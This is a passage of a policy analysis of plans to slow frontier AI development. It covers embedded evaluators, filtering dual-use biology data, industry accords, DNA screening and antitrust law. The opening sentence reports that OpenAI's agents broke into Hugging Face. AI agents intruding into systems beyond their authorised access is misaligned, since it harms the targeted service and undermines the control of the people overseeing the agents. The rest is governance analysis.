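On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. His plan has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

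1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this needs government support for legal reasons, which would probably include an exemption from antitrust law.
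3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the meantime, Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States.

Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. For a company acting alone, admitting evaluators is a moderate burden, whereas slowing down could lose it its competitive position. Starting with evaluators also makes sense if companies mainly lack assurance about each other, since Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better once embedded evaluators can verify them.

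Employees had asked for something similar two months earlier in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which requested tools to verify a slower pace. Such tools may be hard to build. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work. A verifier that only measured computing power could therefore miss a doubling in the rate of progress. Data exclusion is easier to check in this respect because it concerns what went into a model, not how fast a whole company is advancing.

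### What an embedded evaluator could confirm about training data

By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR's team can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing the redacted content.

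Training data is not on that list of exclusions. An evaluator with an employee's access to it could read the filter's code, see which threshold the team used, and question the engineers separately about what they removed. The evaluator could also run an independent search on the company's machines and compare the hash of the searched data set with the one in the training logs. These checks would together give good evidence that the declared data was clean and fair evidence that the company had used it. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results from tests on finished models are hard to apply beyond the specific settings tested. A data audit would avoid this problem because it examines something the developer has already done.

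Repeating a segment of training requires running the real code, so an evaluator who cannot see the model's architecture would have trouble doing it. Company staff could run the segment while the evaluator watched, but the evaluator would then have to trust that the staff ran the right thing.

Undeclared training is harder to rule out, since six people can't watch every chip. Anthropic's plan for when AI greatly accelerates research could help. In its policy, the company promises "eyes on everything", meaning central logs of all critical development work. It would use AI to search the logs for, among other things, training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. If evaluators could search the same logs, a company would have to falsify or omit entries to hide an extra training stage, which would involve more people and more risk of discovery.

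The evaluators who know most about dangerous biology may not have the most access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, which has given developers lists of dangerous topics for filtering, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Biologists would need something closer to METR's access to check whether a company had excluded dual-use data.

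Evaluators also have to convince people who can't see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, although they could share their main conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said this assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme.

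Redaction should do less damage to a report on data exclusion. A rival mainly needs to know which definition the evaluator used, how much excluded material remained and how thorough the search was. None of this reveals much about how to build a better model. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, so companies would have to agree beforehand which figures an evaluator may release.

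Another precaution could make it harder for companies to compare themselves with each other. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says the measures under discussion include barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but each company would then have different evaluators, who might define dual-use data differently or search less thoroughly. Two companies that want to verify a shared promise would do better with a single team, or at least a common test that both teams have to run.

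Independence is a further concern. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A competitor would have more reason to believe METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it free use of their models.

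### Who matched the pledge

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Google DeepMind also supported the call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Later in September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which is a looser requirement than giving evaluators permanent access.

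Putting the pledges into practice took longer. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed evaluators' "editorial independence". But sources told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Within days, Anthropic had become more flexible with at least some evaluators. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not describe all of its discussions accurately, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

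OpenAI was still finalising contracts with assessors in October and promised details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, such a dispute can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, and interviews are one of the few ways to learn about undeclared training.

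### Whether matching can replace a contract

Public matching has one clear advantage, which is that companies can start with something small. In the weakest-link example, where full participation brings each company 100, a company that has to commit all 60 at once needs a 60 percent chance that the others comply. Suppose instead that the companies begin with a visible step that costs 10, such as letting evaluators inspect their filters, and spend the other 50 only if everyone has taken it. Let r be the chance that all four rivals match the first step, and g the chance that they then finish. A company expects

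r(100g − 50) − 10

from starting, provided that g is above one half, since otherwise it would stop after the first step. If rivals that match are certain to finish, r has to exceed only 0.2, which means trusting each of the four at about 67 percent instead of 88. If g is 0.7, r has to exceed 0.5. A small first step therefore helps a lot, but only if it says something about what a company will do later. A cheap step says less, because a company that intends to cheat can afford it too.

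Events since September fit this fairly well. Anthropic took a visible step of moderate cost, OpenAI promised to match it, and other companies moved some way in the same direction. Slowing down costs much more, and there is little evidence that any company has matched another in doing so. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* gives METR's review period as mid-August to late October, so most of the acceleration METR found came before Amodei's essay. The review can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards.

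Amodei has said that practices also spread through recruitment. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but notes that candidates may cite a practice because they want the job. His larger objection is that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that even its best practices are inadequate. Recruits and customers also can't see what a company left out of its training data, so excluding dual-use data would put this pressure on rivals only if an evaluator published the result.

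Matching a rival's pledge does little to reduce a company's temptation to break it. An embedded evaluator might catch a company that publicly matches the pledge while secretly keeping the dual-use data, but the only penalty for breaking a public pledge is embarrassment, and companies can withdraw such pledges at will. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so a rival that had excluded data in reliance on the old version might get no warning.

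## What AI companies have signed together

A document that several companies sign can be harder to abandon than a promise one company makes alone, because the other signatories will want an explanation. Since 2025, rival AI companies or their chief executives have signed three: an agreement to share information about threats, a letter asking the US Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, and an accord with the White House. As of early December 2026, neither these nor any other public agreement obliges a developer to exclude dual-use data, but the three documents show which burdens the companies will accept together. The DNA synthesis industry has 17 years of experience with a voluntary safeguard that costs its members money.

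### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI developers launched in July 2023 and support financially. In testimony to a US congressional subcommittee in June, its director, Meserole (2026), named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The six do not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information about dangers from frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three subjects:

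- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model or tamper with it
- dangerous abilities, such as giving help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks

Members choose what to share, so a company that keeps a discovery to itself breaks no promise. Only other members receive what is shared, and the Frontier Model Forum has announced no outside checks or penalties. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each company contributes.

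Companies still have good reason to take part. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on another, so members benefit from each other's warnings. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, an online commentary that relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by distillation. Sharing these methods protects the companies' own revenue, so it is weak evidence that they would accept a loss to benefit the public.

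The agreement could still help with data exclusion, because it gives a developer a safe way to show its rivals evidence of a dangerous ability. Members have also used it to write guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts and to build data sets for testing those responses. This work concerns models' answers rather than their training data, but companies could use a shared test to compare their filters. They could also tell each other what share of documents they remove, which none has been willing to publish in detail. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information, which suggests that some still hesitate.

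### Data filtering as an option for members

In July 2025, the Forum published a list of ways to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) also indicates how many members mention each technical safeguard in their published safety frameworks. Some examples:

| Status in July 2025 | Safeguards |
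|---|---|
| In every member's framework | Training models to refuse dangerous requests; automated monitoring of requests and answers |
| In some members' frameworks | Data filtering; specially trained classifiers; monitoring accounts for patterns of abuse; releasing a model in stages |
| Experimental or proposed | Verifying users' identities; teaching a model false information; secretly slowing down suspicious users |

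The two safeguards that every member mentions offer little protection once someone has downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it. Data filtering offers more, but only some frameworks mention it, and those companies haven't necessarily promised to do it. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lists "unlearning or data filtering" as one technique among several, which leaves the company free to choose another.

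Members don't have to adopt anything on the list. The Frontier Model Forum says it is not "intended to be prescriptive" and makes no claim about which combination of safeguards is best. The Forum is cautious about filtering because knowledge that could help someone modify a pathogen also helps scientists develop vaccines, and because a model may be able to infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. These are fair objections to imposing one filter on every model, but not to an agreement that members tell each other what they remove.

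Identity checks had low status in 2025, which is also a problem for any plan to offer a fuller model only to vetted scientists. Companies have since gained more experience with restricted access, but mostly for cybersecurity.

The Forum also explains why AI companies might look for safeguards outside their own industry. As training gets cheaper, other developers will build equally capable models, perhaps without any safeguards, and the precautions taken by today's leading companies will then offer less protection. Checks on the physical materials for a weapon, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work whichever model the weapon's maker consulted.

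### A letter to Congress about synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA online by sending a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Suppliers that screen orders compare the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If either check raises a concern, staff can ask questions or refuse the order.

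American law has no general requirement that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders. In June 2026, the heads of four rival AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and OpenAI) signed a letter asking Congress to require screening, both by these suppliers and by companies that make DNA-printing machines. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed too, according to Quartz (2026). The signatories also want suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace an attack to its source even if no single sequence looked dangerous. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) gives the full text.

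The AI executives promised nothing on behalf of their own companies, so an auditor would have nothing to check. DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost, in software, staff and lost or delayed orders. AI companies would share the benefit and would also be less likely to be blamed for a biological attack.

The letter still deserves to be taken seriously, because several suppliers wanted the same rule. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which both make synthetic DNA, were among the signatories. Screening is also a good safeguard because it can stop someone who used an unfiltered model or no AI at all.

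The Forum suggests that AI companies could also help by telling suppliers about new ways of misusing AI and working with them on better screening software. Neither step would be expensive for a frontier developer, but the signatories did not commit their companies to either.

Data exclusion is still necessary even with screening. Suppliers find dangerous orders mainly by comparing them with known sequences, and people may be able to use biological models to design harmful sequences that don't closely resemble any of them. A model that has never trained on viral data should be worse at designing such sequences.

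### What DNA suppliers learned from doing it voluntarily

DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. By then, scientists had known for years how to reconstruct a virus from strands of DNA. Members agreed to screen orders at their own expense, while suppliers outside the consortium could sell to the same customers without that cost or delay.

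Suppliers that already screen are in a similar position to the companies in the five-developer example when part of the cost is customers lost to competitors. In that case, even a purely selfish company has a reason to want a rule for the whole industry, which is probably why these suppliers have asked for regulation.

In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a UK analysis that found screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar result in the United States. This is a good return for society, but a supplier that pays the £1 breaks even only if it receives at least 29 percent of the benefit (1 ÷ 3.5). Most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise be victims of an attack, so a supplier is unlikely to get that much except through its reputation.

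Even so, the letter's signatories say that many of the largest suppliers already screen and keep records. The consortium therefore seems to have achieved something that theory would not predict for a purely selfish industry, perhaps because the cost is modest and the companies care about public trust. But the Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that some suppliers still did not screen. Neither source estimates their share of the market, and even a small share could leave a serious gap. If suppliers handling 90 percent of orders screened them, a person with bad intentions would look for a supplier among those handling the other 10 percent.

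On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced a federal framework from 2024 with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for research in the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that print it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

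- run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through approved screening software
- verify its customers
- report suspicious orders
- keep its records for at least eight years

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will approve the software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. It will also test suppliers by trying to defeat their screening. An auditor could test a company's data filter similarly. Laboratories that break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

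Under the policy, a supplier that skips screening loses customers instead of gaining them. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier makes a profit of 20 on every 100 of sales, and that screening all its orders would cost 2 of that profit. If it would lose its federally funded customers by not screening, it does better to screen as long as they account for more than a tenth of its sales. A government can therefore influence a whole company by controlling a fairly small part of its business. Governments could use their purchases of AI models in the same way.

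The policy does not cover private customers, so a supplier that sells only to them still has little reason to screen. A later administration could also weaken the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding. Only legislation would bind every supplier. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a screening bill in February, and by November bipartisan bills were pending in the Senate and the House. The letter's signatories had asked Congress to act during the current session, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative now hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It wants the law to cover all suppliers, including those that sell abroad, and to have NIST test screening software against sequences designed with AI.

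Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules on market access may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening because they want to sell in the United States. She also describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. A comparable rule for AI could influence foreign developers that want American customers, but would have less effect on open-weight models that people download for free.

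Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules in its own favour, as a risk of legislation. Large suppliers that already screen could support requirements that small competitors can't afford. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards would have the opposite effect, partly because free screening software has made compliance much cheaper. AI companies would face the same suspicion if they asked for a rule on training data. Running a filter adds very little to the cost of training, but small developers may not be able to pay experts to define the excluded material. A public definition and a free filter would remove much of that disadvantage.

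### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Of the six companies, only Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Forum. Amazon and Microsoft, which are also members, did not sign the accord.

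Each company promised to set up four layers of control and audit. None of the layers explicitly covers training data, though each could apply to it indirectly.

| Layer | What the company promises | Possible use for data exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including in biosecurity and chemical threats | Tests of how much a model knows about weapons |
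| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | A check on the company's filter, if it has one |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | An independent search of the training data, if the company allows it |
| Board committee | To oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | Evidence that the directors knew what the company excluded |

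Companies that signed the accord promised to monitor their models' abilities that pose biological and chemical risks, but they did not promise to limit those abilities. A company could train on everything it finds, measure how much the model helps with weapons, and report the result to its board without breaking the accord. The outside auditor only assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what its controls are meant to do, one that doesn't filter its training data could still get a perfect report.

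Each company pays for its own staff and auditor, which costs little compared with giving up a commercially useful ability. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The six auditors could therefore use different tests, making it impossible to tell which company was most careful.

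A company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty. This makes the accord weaker than the arrangement in the nuclear industry, whose self-regulatory body can rely on a government regulator to impose sanctions. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Zuckerberg welcomed the fact that the heads of every major American lab had made the same commitment. Journalists and employees can hold a company to a shared public promise, but the promise gives a competitor little reason to believe that the company has kept dangerous material out of its models.

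### What has followed the accord

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will lead it with three other officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. That deadline would fall around the start of February 2027.

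Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

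Deadlines improve on the original text because outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. Some companies may find this easy, such as Anthropic, which already has embedded evaluators who may meet the requirement for an outside assessment. But the White House has not named an auditor for the group, and no common standard for training data has appeared. If each company writes its own minimum standards, those standards may differ as much as developers' current definitions of dangerous data.

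The January deadline is still the best opportunity so far for data exclusion. The six companies could include a filter for dual-use biology data in their minimum standards, at least for open-weight models, where the case for filtering is strongest. This would affect Nvidia directly, because it helped release the open-weight biological model Evo 2. The companies could use the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels to define which biological sequences to exclude, and the auditors they are already hiring could check the filtering. But competitors would be deciding together what to leave out of their products, so they would need to know whether competition law allows it.

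## Competition law and agreements between AI developers

An agreement among AI developers to exclude dual-use data is a joint decision by rivals about what to leave out of their products. Such decisions are suspect under competition law (antitrust law in the United States), and their legality depends heavily on the details. AI companies can warn one another about threats with little legal risk. Jointly limiting the pace of AI development is much riskier, and subscribers have already sued four developers for allegedly agreeing to do so. A common list of excluded data falls between these two in risk, and careful design can greatly affect how a court would view it.

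### What Section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade in some way, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sets out the two standards they use. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, by weighing their effects on competition. This usually takes three steps:

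1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering output or quality.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the companies must show that the agreement also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

An agreement to exclude data could cause trouble at the first step, because a judge may see it as a restriction of output. Competitors who agree to produce less can charge more, and those who agree to make a worse product similarly give customers less for the same price. A vaccine laboratory can switch to a rival if one developer removes virology from its model, but not if all of them agree to remove it. Supporters of the agreement want to rule out switching because an attacker could do it too.

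Courts are more lenient when a restriction serves a larger legitimate project. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* distinguishes "naked" restraints, which are unconnected to any real collaboration, from ancillary ones, which are part of one. A promise by five companies to exclude biology from their models' training data would look like a naked restraint on its own, but it might be ancillary if it belonged to a joint programme that developed filters, tested them and certified the results.

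Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company is free to slow down or exclude data on its own. Felstead uses OpenAI's charter to show how hard it can be to separate unilateral action from agreement. In the charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it presumably needs the other project's consent to assist it. Conditional commitments carry a similar risk. A company that publicly offers to exclude data if four named rivals do the same, and gets four public acceptances, has come close to making an agreement. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard is safer, because Anthropic would be reacting to what a rival had already done and asks for nothing in return.

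A mistake can be expensive, because private plaintiffs can sue and collect three times their actual damages. In the first five-developer example, a working agreement brings each company 40. If losing a lawsuit would cost a member 400, a 10 percent chance of losing cancels that gain. If plaintiffs could recover only their actual damages, the loss would be 133, and the chance of losing would have to reach about 30 percent to cancel the gain. As Felstead points out, legal uncertainty can therefore deter companies even from agreements that would probably survive in court.

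### Why danger alone is no defence

The US Supreme Court set the main limit on safety defences in 1978, in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States. The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that companies can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful in their industry, and that anyone who believes this should take the argument to Congress. It also refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services, saying that such an exception would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

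AI companies that want to slow down together would be making much the same argument as the engineers, as would companies that defended an exclusion agreement by saying that each would otherwise skip the safeguard for fear of losing customers. That reasoning may persuade economists and legislators, but it is a poor defence in court. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested that the 1978 decision may prevent agencies and courts from weighing lost competition against safety at all.

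Companies therefore need a defence based on the agreement's effect on competition. They could argue that excluding dual-use data hardly reduces competition, since O'Brien and colleagues measured almost no loss of general ability in filtered models and developers would still compete on everything else. They could also argue that a common standard helps buyers, who can't easily tell which models are safe, by letting them choose a certified one. The first argument seems stronger, but it needs evidence from frontier models and doesn't address virologists, who might lose a great deal.

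### What the standard-setting cases allow

The Supreme Court has been more sympathetic to safety standards, even though they too keep products off the market. In Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988), it observed that companies that agree on a product standard implicitly agree not to make or buy certain products. But it said a standard can greatly benefit competition if it rests on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. In that case, makers of steel conduit biased the result by recruiting 230 people to join a private association and vote against allowing plastic electrical conduit in its model code. The association rejected plastic conduit, and the steel companies later lost the lawsuit over the vote.

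In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a manufacturer claimed that an industry association had refused to approve its gas burner after unfair tests influenced by competitors, and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Court let the case proceed. American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982) concerned volunteers, one of whom worked for a leading manufacturer, who interpreted the society's safety code for boilers. They produced a letter that the manufacturer used to persuade customers that a rival's device was unsafe. The Court held the society itself liable.

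A list of excluded data would resemble these safety standards in form. But while a boiler standard mostly protects the people who buy and use boilers, excluding virology data protects third parties and makes the model worse for some of its buyers. A court could reasonably think this difference matters, and none of the three cases settles whether it does.

### Four agreements in rising order of risk

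| Agreement | What the companies would do | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Warn each other about jailbreaks, attempted thefts and dangerous abilities | Almost none, if the information stays technical | Low |
| A common test | Measure how much their models know about weapons in the same way | Small, if each company decides what to do about the result | Low to moderate |
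| A common list of excluded data | Keep the same material out of training | Ends competition over one kind of knowledge, which a small group of customers wants | Moderate, depending on design |
| A joint limit on pace | Train or release new models more slowly than they otherwise would | All customers wait longer for better models | High |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share threat information. An analysis by lawyers on Mondaq treats sharing model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as safer under competition law than discussing capabilities, training investment and release dates. A warning can contain both kinds of information. For example, a developer that warns a rival "our next model gives real help with pathogens" also reveals that a stronger model is coming.

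A common test has the same problem if companies use it on models they have not released. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. An outside evaluator could avoid the problem by running the tests and keeping the scores confidential until release. The legal risk rises if the companies also agree not to release a model that fails, because that agreement restricts which products they offer.

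A common list of data to exclude goes further than a test, since every member commits to leaving something out. But it covers only one input to training and does not limit prices, release dates or how much training a company may do. A court would probably judge it under the rule of reason, particularly if an independent body had written the list.

A joint limit on pace is the hardest to defend. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers notify each other when a model fails a safety threshold and all pause until they fix the problem. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as a restriction of output. The companies could present evidence of danger, but they would still be arguing that competition had become too intense, an argument the Supreme Court rejected in 1978.

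### Designing a common list that a court might accept

Companies can reduce the legal risk of a common list by keeping it narrow. A list of viral families and types of measurement, such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, would affect far fewer customers than a promise to avoid "dangerous biology". The list could apply only to models that anyone can use, leaving members free to compete to offer fuller models to vetted scientists. This would make it harder for a plaintiff to argue at the third step that a less restrictive agreement would have worked.

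Membership should be open to any developer on the same terms, and members should not refuse to deal with companies that stay out. In Radiant Burners, much of the harm came from utilities refusing to supply gas for an unapproved product. The equivalent here would be cloud companies agreeing not to host unfiltered models. Publishing the list and a free filter would help small developers join.

An independent body should write the list and settle disputes about its meaning, because competitors have conflicting interests in the details. A company that sells a restricted biology model to vetted scientists would profit if every free, open-weight model lacked that knowledge, so its experts have a reason to favour a long list. In both the steel-conduit and boiler cases, people with such interests controlled the result. Companies could give technical evidence to the body, but scientists without a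 financial stake should make the decisions.

The last precaution is to keep commercial plans out of the arrangement and out of the auditor's reports. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a lawsuit against casino hotels in Atlantic City that gave their current, non-public prices to the same software company. A federal appeals court revived the case in July 2026, although the appeals court for the western states had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) concludes that liability in both cases depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information. An auditor who inspects five developers' training data can see information far more sensitive than room rates, and should therefore report only on the excluded material, never on release dates or other training data.

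These precautions conflict to some extent with enforcement. A voluntary standard that anyone may leave is the easiest to defend legally, but it does the least to stop a company from cheating. If members punish a company for training on forbidden data, they look more like a cartel disciplining a member for competing too hard. A penalty from an independent body with published rules and a right of appeal would probably be easier to defend than one that competitors agreed on in private.

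### Ways to get more certainty

Companies have several existing routes to legal comfort, though none fully covers a common list.

| Route | What it covers | What it gives companies | Limit for a common list |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and exchange of research information | The rule of reason, actual instead of triple damages, and possible recovery of legal fees | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
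| Agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity information | Technical information about cyber threats | An assurance that well-designed sharing is unlikely to raise concerns | Doesn't cover agreements about what a product contains |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | A genuine exemption from antitrust law | Covers cybersecurity, not training data in general |
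| Justice Department business review letter | A specific plan that companies submit | A statement of how the department views the plan | Doesn't bind private plaintiffs |

Developers could build and test a shared filter under the research act, but the act might not cover a promise to apply that filter to commercial models, because a plaintiff could call the promise a restriction of output. Felstead wants Congress to amend the act to allow restrictions that companies can link to a specific risk, for a limited time and subject to review. His proposal mainly concerns pauses, but it would also fit a list of excluded data with a renewal date.

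In the 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, distinguished technical details, such as the signature of an attack, from information about prices, costs or strategy. They could issue a similar statement about exchanging filters and lists of dangerous material. According to Mondaq, however, such guidance only describes how the agencies will use their discretion. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue.

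Companies lost another source of guidance in December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines, issued in 2000, described "safety zones" for agreements that were unlikely to do harm. One zone required the members' combined market share to be no more than 20 percent, and another required at least three independent rival research efforts. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would fail both tests, so restoring the guidelines unchanged would not help much. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were revising the guidelines.

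A business review letter is probably the best available route for a common list, because companies can submit the actual text and get an answer about it. Miller argues more generally, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The meetings on standards that six companies promised in the White House accord give them no legal protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil companies, that officials cannot make an agreement lawful by knowing of it and informally approving it.

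### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published his plan to pace AI development, in which he wrote that the government should mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (*OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Asianet Newsable). By October, the requests had apparently broadened. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, writes that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

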